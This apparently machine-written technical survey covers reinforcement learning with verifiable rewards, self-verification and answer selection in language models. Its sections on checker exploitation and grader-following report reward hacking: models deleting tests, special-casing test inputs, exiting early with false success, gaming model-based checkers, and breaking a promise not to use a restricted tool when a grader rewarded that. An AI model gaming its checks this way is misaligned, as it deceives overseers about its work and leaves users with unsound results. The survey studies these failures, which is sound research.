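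Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking a result, abandoning an approach that is failing, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. This could be a coincidence, since the models differ in many other ways, so the researchers gave Llama the habits and trained it again.

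They first fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions in which another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had demonstrated the habits. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama did about as well as Qwen. When the fine-tuning instead used empty chains of thought, or placeholder text of the same length as the real solutions, it scored only around 30–35%. The improvement therefore came from the content of the examples rather than their length.

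Examples that showed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. This makes sense because the examples made Llama more likely to check and backtrack, and the reinforcement learning that followed still rewarded only correct answers. The result also rules out the explanation that Llama improved by memorising correct answers from the examples, since these examples ended in wrong ones.

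In another experiment, the researchers continued Llama's pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text that they had selected and rewritten to contain many of these habits. Llama again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning, while a control version trained on text with few of the habits improved only a little. The mathematical text was not about Countdown, which suggests that a model can learn useful habits from text unrelated to the task.

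These results are consistent with how the training step works. An update can strengthen only what appears in the model's own attempts, so a model that never backtracks has no successful backtracking to learn from. When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. Qwen later stopped commenting on its checks in words and tried one combination after another until it found the answer, and counting words such as "wait" would have missed this.

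The study covers two small models and one game, Countdown, which mostly requires trying combinations and checking them. Gandhi and colleagues point out that other tasks may depend on different habits.

### Worked examples and the full R1

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read, it mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and it had been trained on little besides mathematics, code and logic. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, starting again from the same base model.

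The company first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of worked examples in a readable, conversational style. It then applied reinforcement learning with an additional reward for keeping to one language, measured as the share of words in that language. Next it had the model generate many solutions, kept the good ones, and added examples of other tasks such as writing. It fine-tuned the base model again on the resulting set of about 800,000 examples. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with scores from reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people would prefer or which are safe.

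| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| Base model after first worked examples | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| Base model after 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

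The extra stages improved R1's usefulness much more than its mathematical reasoning. R1 did far better than R1-Zero on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of another model. But its AIME score was only two points higher, and its GPQA Diamond score was four points lower. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8%, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero.

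DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked examples because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model could discover. People often leave out the checking and failed attempts when they write up a solution. The scores only partly support this idea. R1-Zero did better on some reasoning tests, but training the base model on a few thousand examples raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0% before any reinforcement learning. For a model like Llama-3.2-3B, which rarely checks its work, such examples may determine whether it learns a lot or very little.

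Fine-tuning on another model's solutions is called distillation, and it works particularly well for small models. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model scored 72.6% when fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples instead. The distilled model also scored higher on GPQA Diamond (62.1% to 55.0%) and on a set of recent programming problems (57.2% to 40.2%). Even a distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the AIME, three times GPT-4o's score.

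Distillation takes much less compute than reinforcement learning, but it needs a stronger model to supply the solutions. It also makes the smaller model's chain of thought harder to interpret. The smaller model may write "let me check" only because the phrase appeared in the text it learned to imitate, whereas in R1-Zero the phrase persisted through millions of attempts in which only correct answers and the required format were rewarded.

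### Rewarding steps as well as answers

A reward for the final answer doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. A process reward model instead scores each step of a solution. DeepSeek tried this and abandoned it. Its researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder still to decide whether a step was correct, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labels too expensive. The model being trained could also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring model. They still found process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions.

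The case for judging the working has since grown stronger. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s gets the correct answer, 1/4, by a method that fails on almost every other fraction. A program that checks only the answer would still give full marks. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found errors of reasoning in 20–40% of the correct solutions from three models. When they trained one model with ordinary RLVR, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model identified the flaws, and such judges can be too strict. Some that the researchers tested objected to trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

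Solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning can still be useful early in training, when a model finds few sound ones. Treating them as failures from the start slowed early gains but led to better AIME scores later. Ding and colleagues therefore gave sound correct solutions a reward of 1, flawed correct ones 0 and wrong ones −1, so that the penalty for flawed solutions takes effect automatically as the model improves. In a group of eight with one sound solution, one flawed and six wrong, the mean reward is −0.625, so the flawed solution is above average and becomes more likely. In a group with five sound solutions, two flawed and one wrong, the mean is 0.5, so the flawed solutions are below average and become less likely.

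In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people examine the working of a small Qwen model trained on final answers. The most common fault was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. The fault most relevant to memorisation was what they called a miracle step, in which the right result appears after working that doesn't lead to it.

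The researchers then asked the model for its 64 most likely direct answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flaw. This suggests that the model sometimes had access to the answer before it started and wrote working to fit it. Memorisation is a likely cause, but 64 guesses is a lot, and a model could also narrow the possibilities with a rough calculation.

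Larger models also reach correct answers through flawed working. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions on which the small model's correct answers had all come from flawed working. The working was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26, and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were chosen to invite this kind of error, the rates would probably be lower on ordinary problems.

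To fix this, the researchers trained the small model with a reward based on a marking guide for each problem, which covered the working as well as the answer. Miracle steps became 71% less common. The share of 2024 AIME problems that the model could solve with sound working in at least one of 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Step rewards are more promising than DeepSeek's early experience suggested, at least where someone can write a guide for each problem. Other methods reward a model for assessing its own solutions correctly.

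### When training exploits the checker

A model can learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In programming, known examples include deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and ending the program early with a signal that reports success. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) examines another method, looking up the real fix for a bug instead of working it out. Developers often build training tasks by copying a public software project and resetting it to a version from before a bug was fixed, but the copy may still contain later versions that include the fix.

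Checkers that are themselves language models have other weaknesses. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that some have accepted meaningless symbols or a stock opening phrase as a correct answer. The training step makes such loopholes dangerous even if a model rarely finds them. If one attempt in eight passes by a trick and the other seven fail, the trick gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a genuine solution would have received.

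Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, describe a case that closely resembles memorisation. They gave models a set of trains, some going east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the directions, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead listed the direction of each train. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only whether the output gave the right direction for the trains in the question. Such a list can't predict the direction of a new train. The shortcut appeared in models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral, which were trained without it. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that RLVR was the cause.

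Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to the problem. According to *Wrong the Same Way*, one side holds that the hacks are already present in the base model and that training still works when the checker makes a fair number of errors. The other side points to experiments in which training greatly amplified a small initial tendency to cheat. The kind of error probably matters, because a checker that always accepts the same trick rewards it every time it appears, while random mistakes favour no particular behaviour (some experimenters have handed out rewards at random).

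*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) explains that the usual warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while performance on the real task falls. When DeepSeek trained a model with its helpfulness reward model, the reward rose but the Codeforces score fell. It therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about failed training runs, the engineer Verma recalls a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Developers can spot this only if they keep a separate test that isn't used in the reward. Flawed reasoning is harder to detect because accuracy may keep rising.

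### Learning what the grader rewards

A model might go beyond individual tricks and learn to look for whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late stage of one model's training. The model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

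To measure this tendency, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders rewarded a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then got the same programming tasks, and the style each one used indicated whether it was following what its graders or its users supposedly preferred. Giving graders and users opposite preferences also guards against a simpler explanation, that the documents made one style more likely just by mentioning it.

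They applied the test to versions of o3 from successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions followed the grader more often, even against the stated wishes of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the models' preference for one over the other stayed small throughout the run, so the change was specific to graders.

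The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task it could complete only by using the tool. What the documents had said the grader would reward strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise, but made little difference to the early version.

To check the method, the researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards. On one measure, its average preference for the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, with weaker training of this kind, changed much less. The method therefore seems to detect a real difference. However, the o3 results come from one training run and don't show how the released model behaved after safety training.

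## Training a model to judge and correct its own solutions

Models that get better at solving problems don't reliably get better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so researchers have tried training models directly to judge and correct their own work.

### The gap between solving and judging

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen models on mathematics problems with ordinary RLVR, then had each one judge whether another model's solutions were right. This training made only the largest model a noticeably better judge. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 68.8%, while the 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 59.8% to 55.2% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's barely changed, from 45.6% to 46.0%.

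The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same gap in a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan. It gives no measurements, and three of Chen's co-authors work at Meituan, so it adds little independent support.

The gap also depends on what the model has to judge. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested how well models trained with reinforcement learning judge their own solutions. Models that solved more problems tended to be better at predicting whether their final answers were right (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect), but worse at judging the reasoning that led to those answers (a correlation of −0.53). This fits Ding and colleagues' finding that, with ordinary RLVR, accuracy rose but the share of correct solutions with flawed working did not fall.

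Even an unreliable checker can be useful. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model that labels each of its steps right or wrong and retries the ones it rejects. They proved that, with unlimited retries, checking improves accuracy as long as the share of right steps the model rejects and the share of wrong steps it accepts add up to less than 1.

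Suppose a model gets 80% of its steps right, and when it checks them, it rejects 10% of the right steps and accepts 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempted steps, it accepts 72 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so about 86% of accepted steps are right. The chance that a ten-step solution is fully correct rises from 11% to 21%. If the model accepted every step, checking would not improve its accuracy.

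Yu and colleagues also trained very small transformers, with 1 to 16 million parameters, to multiply whole numbers and solve sudoku puzzles. Reinforcement learning could make these models reflect more often, but it did not reliably reduce their checking errors. More frequent reflection during training, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is therefore not evidence of better checking.

### SCoRe: learning to correct a first answer

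Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that chat models lost accuracy when they reviewed their own answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) presented SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method for training models to correct their own answers. The model attempts a problem, then is told that its solution might contain an error and that it should correct any error. The instruction is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

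In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. On its first attempt, it multiplied the numbers to get 192 but gave the remainder as 1. On its second, it replaced 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. This left 4 × 6 = 24, and the model gave the correct remainder, 3.

The researchers first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of corrections. The table gives results on 500 problems from MATH, with SCoRe for comparison. The last two columns are shares of all 500 problems.

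| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong solutions paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right solutions | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
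| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Every example of a successful correction starts with a wrong answer. A model trained only on these examples never sees a right answer that it should leave alone, which probably explains why it changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged fixed that problem, but the model then corrected fewer mistakes. In the most extreme case, its revisions never changed whether an answer was right.

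Fine-tuning also changed the mistakes the model made, so the training examples no longer matched the errors it had to fix. In a further test, a model trained on pairs of solutions became better at correcting the original model's first attempts but worse at correcting its own.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model practises on its own current attempts. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the correctness of the second attempt, both attempts improved and the gap between them did not widen. The model had learned to give the best first answer it could and then leave it unchanged. This earns as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes, but it is less useful on new problems because the model will make mistakes it hasn't learned to avoid.

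SCoRe deals with this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The model can't get more reward by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to correct that answer in the second attempt.

The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress:

second-attempt reward = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

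Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 10, a value used in a later reimplementation, the reward is 11 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong, and −10 for turning a right answer into a wrong one.

Removing the first stage lowered second-attempt accuracy from 64.4% to 61.4%, and removing the bonus lowered it to 62.6%. A bonus like this could also teach a model to get its first answer wrong so that it can correct it. There is no sign that this happened with SCoRe, because its first attempts became more accurate during training.

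Kumar and colleagues summarise the result as a 15.6-point gain in self-correction. Before training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between its first and second attempts. After training, it rose by 4.4 points. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems where this happened fell by 14.4 points, while the share that went from wrong to right rose by only 1.2. On the 500 test problems, the trained model corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones.

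The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was smaller still. A model trained to give only one answer scored 61.8% on its first attempt, 2.6 points below SCoRe's second attempt. SCoRe also requires two solutions per problem, although this can be a good use of computation. With 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points when all the solutions were independent, and by 10.5 points when some were corrections of earlier ones.

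SCoRe did better on programming. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming tasks and tested it on another, HumanEval. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, while the original model's rose from 53.7% to 56.7%. These results were the first clear evidence that a model could learn to correct itself through training.

But the skill has limits. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, with SCoRe, then tested how the models responded to an argument against an answer. Every version of a model received the same answers and arguments. The arguments came from 17 challengers, mostly other language models.

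SCoRe improved the models' first answers but did little to improve how they judged opposing arguments. When the original answer was right and the argument was wrong, Qwen ended with the right answer 53.4% of the time without SCoRe training and 49.6% with it, while Gemma improved from 24.8% to 31.9%. Both models usually accepted the argument whether or not it was correct. SCoRe had not trained them on opposing arguments, so the test shows that its benefits don't carry over to this situation, not that it fails at the task it was designed for.

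Abbasloo and Cheng trained other copies of Qwen and Gemma to argue against their own answers, judge the argument and then answer again. Both models then kept right answers 89.4% of the time. But the rate at which they accepted correct arguments fell from 84.0% to 58.3% for Qwen and from 93.2% to 63.0% for Gemma. The average of the two rates rose by 5 points for Qwen and 17 for Gemma, so part of the apparent improvement, especially for Qwen, was greater reluctance to change an answer.

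SCoRe is also awkward to use with current reasoning models, whose first attempts can run to many thousands of tokens. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports that the second attempt often hit the length limit before finishing, because the model has to read the whole first attempt and write a full new solution.

### Training only on judging

Chen and colleagues trained models only to judge their own solutions, the reverse of ordinary RLVR, and then tested whether the models had become better at solving problems.

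In each round, the current model solves a batch of mathematics problems, and a program labels its answers right or wrong using an answer key. The researchers discard malformed or very long solutions, and any problem on which every attempt was wrong. They then choose examples from many different problems so that exactly half are right. The model receives a problem with one of its own answers and judges whether the answer is correct. It earns a reward when its verdict matches the label, and GRPO updates its parameters as usual.

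Balancing right and wrong answers matters because the proportion of right answers changes during training. If 90% of a model's answers were right, it could earn 90% of the available reward by judging every answer correct. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that strategy would earn only 50%.

The labels also have to come from outside the model. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that when a model's own verdict on its answer serves as the reward, the model can raise its reward either by writing better answers or by judging them more leniently, and nothing in the training favours better answers. In one experiment without safeguards, a model lost about 19 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, over 400 training steps.

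When the labels came from an answer key, training the model to judge solutions worked about as well as training it to solve problems. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model after 1,000 steps of each type of training.

| Benchmark | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Tokens when trained to solve | Tokens when trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 65.3% | 59.7% | 3,967 | 1,194 |
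| Minerva | 25.3% | 25.2% | 2,353 | 823 |
| OlympiadBench | 37.8% | 39.8% | 4,543 | 1,168 |
| MATH500 | 70.9% | 74.7% | 2,437 | 783 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.3% | 19.4% | 7,053 | 1,575 |
| AIME 2025 | 18.1% | 11.7% | 6,397 | 1,369 |
| Average | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The averages are almost equal, but the model trained to judge did better on MATH500 and the 2024 AIME and worse on AMC and the 2025 AIME. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 6.4-point difference on the 2025 contest is about two problems. The two smaller models did slightly better on average when trained to judge, scoring 21.7% instead of 20.2% and 29.5% instead of 28.5%.

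The difference in length is much clearer. The 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens after training on judging. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better judgement, which would let the model check its work when something is wrong and skip pointless rechecking. To test this, they collected reasoning on 1,545 problems, used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes, and had each model continue from there. The model trained to judge recovered from the mistakes more often than either the original model or the one trained to solve. However, training on solving may have made responses longer than necessary, so the comparison may exaggerate how much judgement shortens them.

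Practice at judging solutions can help a model solve problems because deciding whether an answer is right often means working through the problem again, which uses many of the same skills. Yu and colleagues had found something similar in their tiny transformers, which learned to solve problems more easily if they also learned to label their steps as right or wrong.

Matching ordinary training was fairly easy in these experiments, however, because both kinds of training added very little. With voting over several attempts, the smallest model scored 52.2% on MATH500 before either kind of training, 54.2% after training on solving and 55.2% after training on judging. The study also covered only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

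Judging practice appears most useful when added to solving practice. When Chen and colleagues alternated between the two, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.3%, compared with 38.9% for solving alone. When they mixed both tasks into every training step, it averaged 37.2%. Meituan took a similar approach with its much larger LongCat model, switching to judging whenever progress on solving stalled. Meituan reports that this sped up training and improved the model's solutions, but gives no figures.

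### DeepSeekMath-V2: judging proofs

Many mathematics problems require a proof and have no final answer for a program to check, so the argument itself must be judged. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to judge proofs and then used it to train another to write them. The researchers found that models trained on final answers often accepted invalid proofs, even ones with obvious logical flaws.

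DeepSeek collected 17,503 proof problems from mathematics competitions and had an earlier model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a mostly sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a proof with a serious error.

The researchers used these scores to train a verifier, a model that describes any problems in a proof and then gives it a score. Its reward depended on how close its score was to the mathematicians' score:

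score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − mathematicians' score|

If the mathematicians gave a proof 0 and the verifier gave it 0.5, the verifier received a reward of 0.5. But this reward ignores the verifier's explanation. Suppose a proof divides by zero in its third line. A verifier could object to the seventh line instead, which has no error, and still receive the full reward for giving the proof 0. Anyone using that feedback to repair the proof would change the wrong line.

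DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier reported were real and justified its score. Mathematicians supplied the training data by rating the verifier's explanations. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier received little reward for an explanation with invented problems, even if its score was correct.

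On proofs held back from training, the average quality rating of the verifier's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced these ratings, and DeepSeek had trained the verifier to get high ratings from it, so the improvement may partly reflect flaws that the meta-verifier fails to detect.

The next step was to train a model to write proofs and assess them. Before this training, the model could improve a proof when the separate verifier pointed out a problem, but it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek had it write a proof followed by an assessment in the same format as the verifier's. As long as the response followed the required format, the reward was:

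reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The verifier assigns the proof score. The self-assessment score is a measure of how close the model's own score was to the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the written analysis. The table below assumes that the written analysis receives the top rating of 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
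|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A failed proof earns a reward of 0.24 if the model scores it 0, and nothing if the model calls it correct. This encourages the model to grade its failures accurately, but it can't earn a high reward by writing bad proofs and grading them accurately. It earns the most by finding and fixing problems in a proof before it finishes.

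As the model wrote better proofs, the remaining mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. DeepSeek had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any problems it reported. If enough of these reports held up, DeepSeek gave the proof the lowest score the verifier had assigned it. If none did, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians.

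In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks, though they give no figures. But if every analysis misses the same flaw, the process labels the proof correct and the verifier learns to keep missing it.

### Repeated revision and contest results

The finished model both writes proofs and judges them, so it can revise its own work. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), DeepSeek had it write a proof, then assess and revise it up to seven times, stopping early if it gave the proof a perfect score. Proofs improved considerably with more revisions. When the model used its own scores to pick the best of 32 proofs, its choices were much better than average.

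For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used far more computation. The model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and analysed every proof 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before any revision. It then took the 64 best proofs and paired each with eight of its analyses, favouring those that reported flaws. The model wrote one revised proof from each pair, so each round produced 512. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 analyses, or after 16 rounds.

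Mathematicians graded the best proofs from this search. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. Both scores reached the gold-medal standard. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. It solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems completely and made small errors on the other.

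DeepSeek's human experts also graded the model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. The model beat Google DeepMind's Deep Think, which had won gold at the IMO, on the easier half and came close to it on the harder half. The scores for the other models came from an earlier paper, so small differences may be due to different graders.

DeepSeek's own verifier scored the revision test and another comparison on 91 in-house problems, where the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results are weaker evidence because DeepSeek had trained its model to write proofs that its verifiers would accept, while the other companies had not.

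The expert grades are much better evidence that the model can judge proofs. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 of its own checks, and when it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real flaws in its proof. The grades are less decisive about memorisation. The Putnam and the China Mathematical Olympiad were held about a year before DeepSeek released the model, so solutions were available online while the company was developing it.

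### Learning to find the mistake

DeepSeek needed mathematicians to rate the verifier's explanations. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need these ratings. It relies on the fact that a model that can't find a mistake on its own can often find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution.

The researchers used the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the problem, an attempted solution and a reference solution, while the student receives only the first two. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's and also rewards the student for correct verdicts. After training, the student can judge new attempts without a reference solution.

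They tested this with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, letting it revise its answers for up to 20 rounds. It solved 20.6% of them with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. It solved 5.5% of the problems that it had failed in all 32 initial attempts, while the much larger Qwen3-32B solved 2.7% without a verifier.

The gains were larger in science. On the hardest group of questions, accuracy was 1.5% without checking, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with a trained one. The model nearly always got these questions wrong without checking, so the scores show how much the method can help with difficult questions rather than how much it would raise an ordinary test score.

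The study supports the idea that judging needs its own training. Ordinary RLVR made the model only slightly better at checking itself, and rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts also helped very little. A correct verdict can show that an attempt failed, but not where it went wrong. To measure how much the explanations mattered, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true ones. Adding an untrained verifier's comments to these verdicts raised accuracy on the less difficult problems by 5.2 points, and using the trained verifier's comments instead added another 3.2 points.

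Wu and Raghunathan found that using a meta-verifier to reward the quality of the explanations had little effect, which appears to conflict with DeepSeek's result. But they used GPT-5.2 because they didn't have access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which was trained on mathematicians' ratings. They also worked on problems with a final answer rather than on proofs. Their result suggests that a general-purpose model can't simply replace a specially trained meta-verifier, but it doesn't show how much DeepSeek's contributed.

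The researchers also trained the solver to revise its answers using the verifier's comments. They started with a solver that more ordinary RLVR no longer improved. Training it to revise raised its first-attempt accuracy without the verifier from 36.7% to 47.7% on the less difficult problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Most of this gain remained when the solver commented on its own work and the researchers used no reference solutions.

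This agrees with Chen's finding that practice at checking can improve solving. SCoRe showed no such benefit, as its first attempts were slightly less accurate than those of a model trained to give a single answer (60.0% against 61.8%). The results may differ because Wu and Raghunathan began with a solver that had already learned what it could from ordinary RLVR, or because their feedback was more specific. Their main experiments used only Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear whether larger models would benefit as much.

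All these methods need an answer key, a reference solution or expert scores at some point in training, but many tasks have none of these. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models in August on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

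## Choosing and revising answers when the model is used

Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by running it many times on each question, then choosing among the answers or having the model repair them. Researchers call the extra computation test-time compute. The main methods are voting, ranking answers by a learned score, running tests, and repeated criticism and revision.

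### Majority vote

The simplest procedure samples many solutions to a question and returns the most common final answer. It requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, but no checker or further training. It doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs may share almost no lines.

Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its solutions, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 5% of them. Among 64 solutions, the right answer should appear about 26 times and each wrong one about three times at most, so the vote will almost certainly be right even though most of the solutions are wrong. On another problem, the model is right 30% of the time but makes one particular mistake 45% of the time, perhaps because it misreads a condition. Voting over 64 solutions lowers the chance of a right answer from 30% to about 8%, and voting over 1,000 lowers it to almost zero,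 because more samples make the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which is wrong on this problem.

The number of samples worth drawing depends on the gap in frequency between the two most common answers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) roughly estimates that identifying the most common answer with 95% confidence takes at most 4 ÷ gap² samples. A gap of 20 percentage points needs up to 100 samples, and a gap of 10 points needs up to 400. Once the most common answer is clear, drawing more samples does not change which answer is chosen.

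OpenAI reported that voting over 64 solutions raised o1's score on the 2024 AIME from 74% to 83%. On GPQA Diamond, voting raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, while GPT-4o gained 5.5 points. GPQA is multiple-choice, which limits how widely either model's wrong answers can vary, but o1 may have gained less because it repeated its mistakes more consistently.

There is some evidence that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Agreement among a reasoning model's answers is therefore weaker evidence that they are right. The overall harm was modest, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the result.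 Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most hard science questions. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens was useful for deciding which questions to vote on.

### Ranking by a learned score

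A second model can score each solution so that the procedure returns the highest-scoring one, which may be correct even if few other solutions reach the same answer. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score to 93%, or 13.9 of 15 problems, by using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 solutions per problem. The comparison with the vote's 83% isn't quite fair, because the vote used only 64 solutions. OpenAI did not describe how it trained the scoring function or how often the function ranked a wrong solution above a correct one.

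A scorer needs training data with reliable labels, and it fails when it scores a wrong solution above a right one. Drawing more samples can make this worse. If only one solution in 1,000 is right, and the scorer gives top marks to one in 200 wrong solutions, a batch of 1,000 will contain about five wrong solutions that score as well as the right one.

### Running tests at the informatics olympiad

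Running a computer program gives firmer evidence of whether it works than a score does. OpenAI relied on this when it entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra programming training, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Like the human contestants, the system had ten hours for six problems and could make 50 submissions per problem.

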